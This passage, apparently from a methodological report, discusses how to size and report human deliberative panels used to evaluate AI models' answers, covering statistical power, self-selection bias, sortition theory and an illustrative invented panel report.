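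The two methods seem to disagree because they test different things. *Can LLMs deliberate?*, which presents the same set of runs, gives a p-value of 0.005 for the improvement. But the 95 percent interval from resampling topics runs from −0.004 to 0.076, which includes zero. The shuffling tests whether the instructions made a difference on these 12 topics, and they almost certainly did. It is less certain that they would help on a new set of topics, which is what the resampling tests. The largest gain, about 0.24, was on a question about a bridge in the Australian city of Fremantle. The effect was negative on Swiss health care and on begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala.

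Flechtner also describes the models' gain as roughly 30 percent of the human gain. This ratio is very uncertain because the human figure comes from only 12 assemblies averaging 34 people each. The interval for the human gain runs from 0.026 to 0.196, so the models' gain could be from 15 percent to slightly more than 100 percent of the human gain, even before allowing for uncertainty in the models' figure.

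The result for diversity is much firmer. Flechtner measured the average distance between members' survey answers, taken over all pairs in a group. Before discussion, it was 18.8 for people and about 6.5 for models. Unlike total variation distance, this measure does not systematically rise or fall with group size, so comparing five agents with an assembly of 34 is fair. Sampling error is also very unlikely to explain such a large gap. During discussion, the average distance fell by 1.2 points among the people and rose slightly among the models.

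In a smaller test, covering three topics and 60 discussions, Flechtner gave each agent one of five viewpoints derived from real participants' answers. The average distance rose to 27.7, well above the human figure, but the index did not improve. The choice of viewpoints probably explains part of the excess. On one topic, a computer sorted 29 participants into five clusters with 1, 2, 2, 10 and 14 members, and every discussion then included one agent from each cluster. One agent in five therefore held a view that only one participant in 29 had held, so the test did not show how models would behave with a realistic mix of opinions.

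Flechtner found that the quality of the models' discussions averaged 2.94 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.98 for a human deliberative poll. The adjusted p-value was 0.052, and *Can LLMs deliberate?* calls the two "statistically indistinguishable". A p-value just above 0.05 is weak support for that claim, but the models' discussions seem about as good on this measure. If the scores were independent, the 90 percent interval for the gap would run from about −0.07 to −0.02, so an equivalence test with a limit of 0.1 would have better supported the same conclusion.

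Flechtner also summarises a 2025 study by Kreia Umbelino and Veri that compared 54 models with 526 people from 24 deliberations. People scored 0.34 on the index and models 0.18 on average. People consistently did better than 23 of the models and were "on par" with the other 31. Each deliberation had only about 22 people, so if "on par" means that the study found no significant difference, some of those 31 models may still score well below people.

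## Choosing the panel size and reporting the result

The panel size needed depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. A few dozen people can show that a rule is very popular, but not whether its support is 50 or 55 percent. Spada and Peixoto call the acceptable margin of error a political choice rather than a statistical one. They note that an assembly may need more precision to rank the top three issues for a political agenda than to vote on one proposal, because small errors can change the ranking.

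### From the claim to the number of people

Statisticians usually choose a sample size by fixing the power, which is the chance that a study detects a difference of a given size if there is one. The common target is 80 percent, with a 5 percent risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist. If p₀ is the dividing line and p₁ is the true level of support, a simple random sample needs

n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

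NIST's *Sample sizes required*, part of an online handbook from the US standards agency, derives this kind of formula for the share of defective items in a production process. By this formula, a panel needs about 780 people to tell 55 percent from 50. The top of the fraction is 0.98 + 0.42, or 1.40. Dividing that by 0.05 gives 28, and 28 squared is about 780.

Group discussion and dropout both raise the required panel size. With the earlier design effect of 1.45 for groups of 10, about 1,140 people need to finish, rather than 780. If organisers expect a tenth of members to leave, they should divide by 0.9 and seat about 1,260. The table gives rounded figures for other claims. Its last row is for an equivalence test, assuming the model's answers match the public's exactly.

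| Claim | Independent people | With group discussion | With 10% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority exists, when true support is 65% | 85 | 120 | 140 |
| The same, at 60% | 190 | 280 | 310 |
| The same, at 55% | 780 | 1,140 | 1,260 |
| The same, at 52% | 4,900 | 7,100 | 7,900 |
| The model is within 5 points of the public | 860 | 1,240 | 1,380 |

Very few mini-publics are large enough for the last three claims. If public support is 55 percent, the interval from even 150 independent people would exclude 50 percent only about one time in five. With 500 people, it would do so about six times in ten.

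A panel's majority can match the population's even when the panel is too small to prove it. If 55 percent of the population holds a view, about 70 independent people are enough for the panel to side with that majority four times out of five, and about 270 are enough for 19 times out of 20. The evaluator needs the other several hundred people in order to show, from the panel's result alone, that its majority is unlikely to be due to chance.

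These sizes assume that another poll with different experts and briefings would give the same result on average. If results vary between polls with a standard deviation of 3 points, a single poll cannot distinguish 55 percent from 50 with 80 percent power, which requires a standard error of about 1.8 points. Even with unlimited members, the power would be only about 38 percent. To make a claim about considered opinion in general, an evaluator would need at least three separate polls.

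Large panels are also hard to run. Spada and Peixoto estimate that an event with almost 1,000 people normally requires hundreds of moderators. If 100 groups of ten each propose one idea, every group then has 100 ideas to consider. Spada and Peixoto cite research in which AI mediators outperformed human ones, which might lower the cost, but they point out that AI does not solve the problem of people refusing to come.

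### Adding random error and bias

More members reduce only the random part of the error. The average squared distance between the panel's result and the truth is

total squared error = variance + bias²

For a random sample of 500 on an evenly split question, the standard error is about 2.2 points and the variance is 5. If self-selection adds a bias of 5 points, the squared bias is 25, which is 83 percent of the combined total of 30. The typical error is the square root of that total, about 5.5 points.

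| Panel size | Bias (points) | Variance | Squared bias | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 5 | 16.7 | 25 | 6.5 |
| 500 | 5 | 5.0 | 25 | 5.5 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.5 | 25 | 5.0 |
| 150 | 2 | 16.7 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 500 | 2 | 5.0 | 4 | 3.0 |

A panel of 150 with a bias of 2 percentage points is more accurate than a panel of any size with a bias of 5. On an evenly split question, the standard error equals the bias when the panel has 2,500 ÷ bias² members, which is 100 for a bias of 5 points and 625 for a bias of 2. Beyond that size, most of the remaining error is bias, and money is probably better spent on recruitment than on more members.

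Redman describes a proposed Australian assembly on housing that would pay each member A$3,000 for eight weekend meetings. At that rate, enlarging a panel from 150 to 500 members would add more than A$1 million in pay alone. With a bias of 5 points, the larger panel lowers the typical error by 1 point. Cutting the bias from 5 to 3.7 points would lower the 150-member panel's error by the same amount.

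How much recruitment spending reduces self-selection bias depends on who it brings in. A slightly higher acceptance rate does little if the gap between accepters and refusers stays the same, so the money should go towards recruiting people who would otherwise refuse for reasons related to the topic, rather than whoever is easiest to add. Very high acceptance would help even if the gap remained. Spada and Peixoto mention a Japanese deliberative poll on federalism with an 88 percent acceptance rate, at which a 10-point gap would leave a bias of only 1.2 points. But organisers count acceptance in different ways, so this rate may not be comparable with the others.

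Money spent on retention can reduce error more than money spent on replacements. Suppose a panel of 500 has a self-selection bias of 4 points, and 50 members leave who are 10 points less favourable to a policy than those who stay. Their departure adds 1 point of bias and brings the total squared error to 30.6. Replacing them with 50 people who think like the remaining members lowers it to 30, whereas persuading the original 50 to stay would have kept it at 21.

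### The theory of panel size

Computer scientists have instead asked how many people a panel needs to make a good decision for everyone. *Can a Few Decide for Many?* (Caragiannis, Micha and Peters, 2024) treats people and policy options as points in a space, where a person likes an option less the further away it is. An option's social cost is its total distance from everyone in the population, and the panel picks the option with the smallest total distance from its own members.

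Their measure, metric distortion, is the expected social cost of the panel's choice divided by the lowest possible social cost, in the worst case that the positions allow, so the best possible value is 1. In one of their examples, three options have social costs of 39, 49 and 101. A random panel of two picks the worst option 38 percent of the time, and the expected social cost of its choice is 1.66 times the minimum.

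Any lottery that gives everyone an equal chance of a seat has a distortion below 3, however many options there are. To bring a uniform lottery's distortion down to 1 + ε with m options, it is enough for the panel size to be a constant multiple of

(1 ÷ ε²) × log(m ÷ ε)

The size of the population doesn't appear in the formula, and the number of options matters little. But the constants in the proof are large, so the formula gives a panel of about 10,000 people for a distortion of 1.1 with two options, and about 15,000 with 100 options. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how the required panel size grows than for choosing a size.

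Much smaller panels did well in simulations. Caragiannis and colleagues drew panels of up to 40 people from records of 2,498 Austrians and 32,561 Americans, and average distortion fell quickly towards 1 as the panels grew. However, they calculated the distances from traits such as sex and education, and the "options" were other people in the data, so the simulations don't show that people with similar traits want similar policies.

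Even when the average is low, a uniform lottery can pick the worst possible panel. Caragiannis and colleagues also studied an algorithm called Fair Greedy Capture, which limits this risk. It finds the tightest cluster containing a proportional share of the population, picks one member at random, sets the others aside and repeats. Any panel it selects with three or more members will choose an option with at most 127 times the minimum social cost. The algorithm did better than the uniform lottery in the simulations, but it requires data on the position of everyone, including people who never answered the invitation.

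Brustle and colleagues extended the theory to an unlimited number of options. They asked how likely a panel is to choose something far from the best option. Let D be the average distance between people and the option that is best for the population. The panel's choice lies within T × D of that option, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if the panel has

2 × log(1 ÷ δ) ÷ log(T² ÷ (4(T − 1)))

members, for any T above 2. With a probability of 95 percent, 51 people are enough for T = 3 and 21 for T = 4. A jury of 12 gets T = 5.4.

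This guarantee rules out only extreme errors. If people's ideal positions on a scale from 0 to 10 are on average 2 points from the best compromise, a panel of 51 could still choose something 6 points away from it. No panel size can guarantee a T of 2 or less in every case, because when the public is split almost evenly between 0 and 10, the average distance is just under 5, and a panel that picks the wrong end is 10 points off.

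Caragiannis and colleagues assume that the panel finds the best option for its own members. Brustle and colleagues object that members may run out of time or bargain strategically, so their budget result, described earlier, allows for an imperfect choice. A similar result covers fairness to groups. If no group on the panel could take its proportional share of the money and spend it in a way that all its members would prefer to the panel's choice, then the same is approximately true of groups in the population, provided the panel is large enough.

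### Why good decisions need fewer people

A panel is most likely to have the wrong majority when the public is almost evenly divided, and in that case the wrong choice does little harm. On a yes-or-no question, let each person's distance be 0 from the option they prefer and 1 from the other. If 52 percent support a policy, an ideal panel of 100 has the wrong majority about a third of the time, but rejecting the policy raises the social cost by only 8 percent, from 48 to 52 per 100 people. At 60 percent support, the wrong choice raises the cost by half, but the panel makes it only about 2 percent of the time. Whatever the level of support, the expected cost is at most about 4 percent above the minimum for a panel of 100 and about 6 percent above it for a panel of 40.

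An evaluator who counts matches can't rely on this result, because a perfect model loses a full point whenever the panel's majority is wrong, even when the question is close. A small panel can therefore be good for making decisions but poor for scoring models. A score that weights each disagreement by the majority's margin would behave more like distortion. The model would then lose 4 points for opposing a 52 percent majority and 80 points for opposing a 90 percent majority.

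All of these results also assume that organisers draw people uniformly from the whole population and that everyone drawn takes part. *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals* (2026), which studies how many sampled voters a fair collective choice requires, contrasts this with most recent work on sortition, which fixes the panel size and sets quotas for its make-up. Brustle and colleagues leave open how quotas affect the required size.

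When panel members are drawn from a self-selected pool, a larger panel can be more likely to decide against the public's majority, because it reflects the pool's majority more reliably. In the earlier example, proposed AI rules had 46 percent support among the public but 54 percent in the volunteer pool. A panel of 40 drawn at random from that pool would back such a rule about 69 percent of the time, and a panel of 1,000 would do so about 99 percent of the time.

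### What a small panel can claim to be

If a panel is statistically representative, an evaluator can apply its verdict to the whole public, with an interval around it. The evaluator can then report that a model's answer agrees with that of most adults, or that the model's figure is within 5 points of the public's. To be representative in this sense, a panel needs enough members, and it needs either a high acceptance rate or good evidence that the people who refused hold similar views to those who accepted. A panel of 40 from a pool with a 4 percent acceptance rate does not meet either requirement.

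Redman's weaker claim is that mini-publics are "broadly representative". He wants a "Goldilocks level" of representation, one that leaves the group small enough to deliberate well. In practice, the claim usually means that the panel matches the population on the traits in its quotas. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* tested how far such quotas help with a trait they leave out. The researchers took 1,151 British survey respondents as the whole population and drew 250 panels of 40 under each of several rules. They then measured how far each panel's levels of concern about climate change were from the population's, using total variation distance:

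| Rule for drawing the panel | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Uniform lottery | 0.094 |
| Quotas on seven demographic traits | 0.095 |
| The same, plus political party | 0.091 |
| The same, plus climate concern | 0.035 |

Demographic quotas did not help, and party quotas barely did, although party and climate concern were moderately related. In the same study, respondents chose which of two invented assembly members would represent them better. Sharing a party or level of climate concern mattered more to them than sharing any demographic trait.

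Everyone in the population was available for these panels, so self-selection didn't affect them as it does real panels. An evaluator with a broadly representative real panel can report that a model's answers agreed with those of a varied group of volunteers, and can name the traits on which the group matched the public. But the evaluator can't treat the panel's percentages as national estimates.

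Spada and Peixoto would give up the claim that a panel represents everyone. One of their alternatives is using a panel to include people whom other processes have missed. After Vancouver's planning process for the Grandview-Woodland area failed to recruit renters, a citizens' assembly in 2014 used a sample designed to include them. A panel like this can show an evaluator which concerns are missing from a model's output. If disabled members explain that they can't use an AI agent's approval screen, and the problem never appears in the model's output, the evaluator has found a gap without needing a percentage.

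Small panels suit this purpose. A random panel of 29 people has a 95 percent chance of including at least one member of a group that makes up 10 percent of the population. The same chance requires 59 people for a group that makes up 5 percent, and 299 for one that makes up 1 percent. Organisers can instead use quotas to guarantee the group a seat. The person must still be willing to speak, and one member may not know the concerns of the whole group.

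Their other reason for small panels is that organised minorities cannot easily capture a lottery. In an online town hall held by the Obama White House, more than 92,000 people submitted questions and visitors cast 3.6 million votes on them. Seven of the ten most popular budget questions were about legalising marijuana, which observers attributed to a pressure group's campaign.

A lottery makes such campaigns much less effective, even with self-selection. If activists are one in a thousand adults and all of them accept the invitation, while 4 percent of everyone else does, activists make up about 2.4 percent of the pool, or one seat in 40. This gives evaluators a good reason to prefer a panel's verdict to an open online vote on how a model should behave. A campaign probably did not produce the panel's verdict, though this doesn't show that most people share it.

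Redman also argues that mini-publics are more representative than traditional consultations. Spada and Peixoto agree that the members of mini-publics are more varied, but suspect this is partly because organisers spend more on recruiting them. They know of only one study that compared random and open invitations for similar events, and it found little difference in inclusiveness.

### A report on an invented panel

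Two reporting standards for AI evaluations cover much of what an evaluator should publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), written for tests of chemical and biological risks, asks developers who compare a model with people to describe how they recruited those people, including anything about the recruitment likely to cause significant sampling bias. It also asks them to report the uncertainty of the human result and any important differences between the human and AI tests. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks evaluators to state which sources of uncertainty they counted, which they left out and why, and what their intervals assume.

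The next table applies these ideas to an invented deliberative poll of 150 people on AI agents. It asked 40 yes-or-no questions.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target public | All adults in the country, after the same briefing and weekend of discussion |
| Acceptance | 300 of 6,000 randomly invited adults (5%) |
| Panel | 150 members; quotas on sex, age, education and region |
| Dropout | 15 members (10%): 9 of 45 under 35, 4 of 60 aged 35–59, 2 of 45 aged 60 or over |
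| Effective sample size | About 96, for 135 people in 15 groups with an assumed within-group correlation of 0.05 |
| Smallest majority detectable with 80% power | 64% |
| Main verdict | 93 of 135 (69%) want agents to ask before every payment |
| 95% interval | 59–77% |
| Worst-case bounds for dropout | 62–72% of the original panel |
| Likely self-selection | Before discussion, support for AI rules averaged 5 points higher than in a national survey |
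| Close questions | 16 of 40, all with majorities below 60% |
| Model's answers | Most common answer over ten runs of each of three wordings |
| Model agreement | 22 of 24 clear questions, 9 of 16 close ones |
| Uncertainty not counted | Self-selection; a different briefing or set of experts |

The main verdict is fairly secure. The lower end of its interval would stay at 50 percent or above even if self-selection had inflated support by 9 points. It would also stay above 50 percent if all 15 people who dropped out had stayed and voted no, but not if both were true. Some of the other clear majorities are less secure. Only 16 of the 24 were at least 65 percent, large enough to remain clear after subtracting the 5-point difference seen in the survey. The model matched 15 of those 16.

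The data allow this statement about the model:

> After discussion, this panel had a clear majority on 24 questions, and the model agreed with the majority on 22 of them. This result does not measure how often the model would agree with adults who decline invitations to such panels.

A headline figure of 78 percent agreement (31 matches out of 40) would be accurate but misleading, because the 9 matches out of 16 on the close questions are about what you'd expect from tossing a coin. The evaluator should also mention that about two of the 40 intervals will miss the true value by chance, and that the threshold for a clear majority depends on the assumed correlation. If the correlation were 0.15, which data from 15 groups can't rule out, the threshold would be 62 percent instead of 60.

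The evaluator also could not say that the model agrees with young adults. Only 36 members under 35 finished, so the margin of error for their answers is at least 16 points, and they had the highest dropout rate of any age group, at 20 percent. If a rival model matched 20 of the 24 clear questions, the evaluator could not rank it lower either, because a two-question lead is never statistically significant in the paired test.
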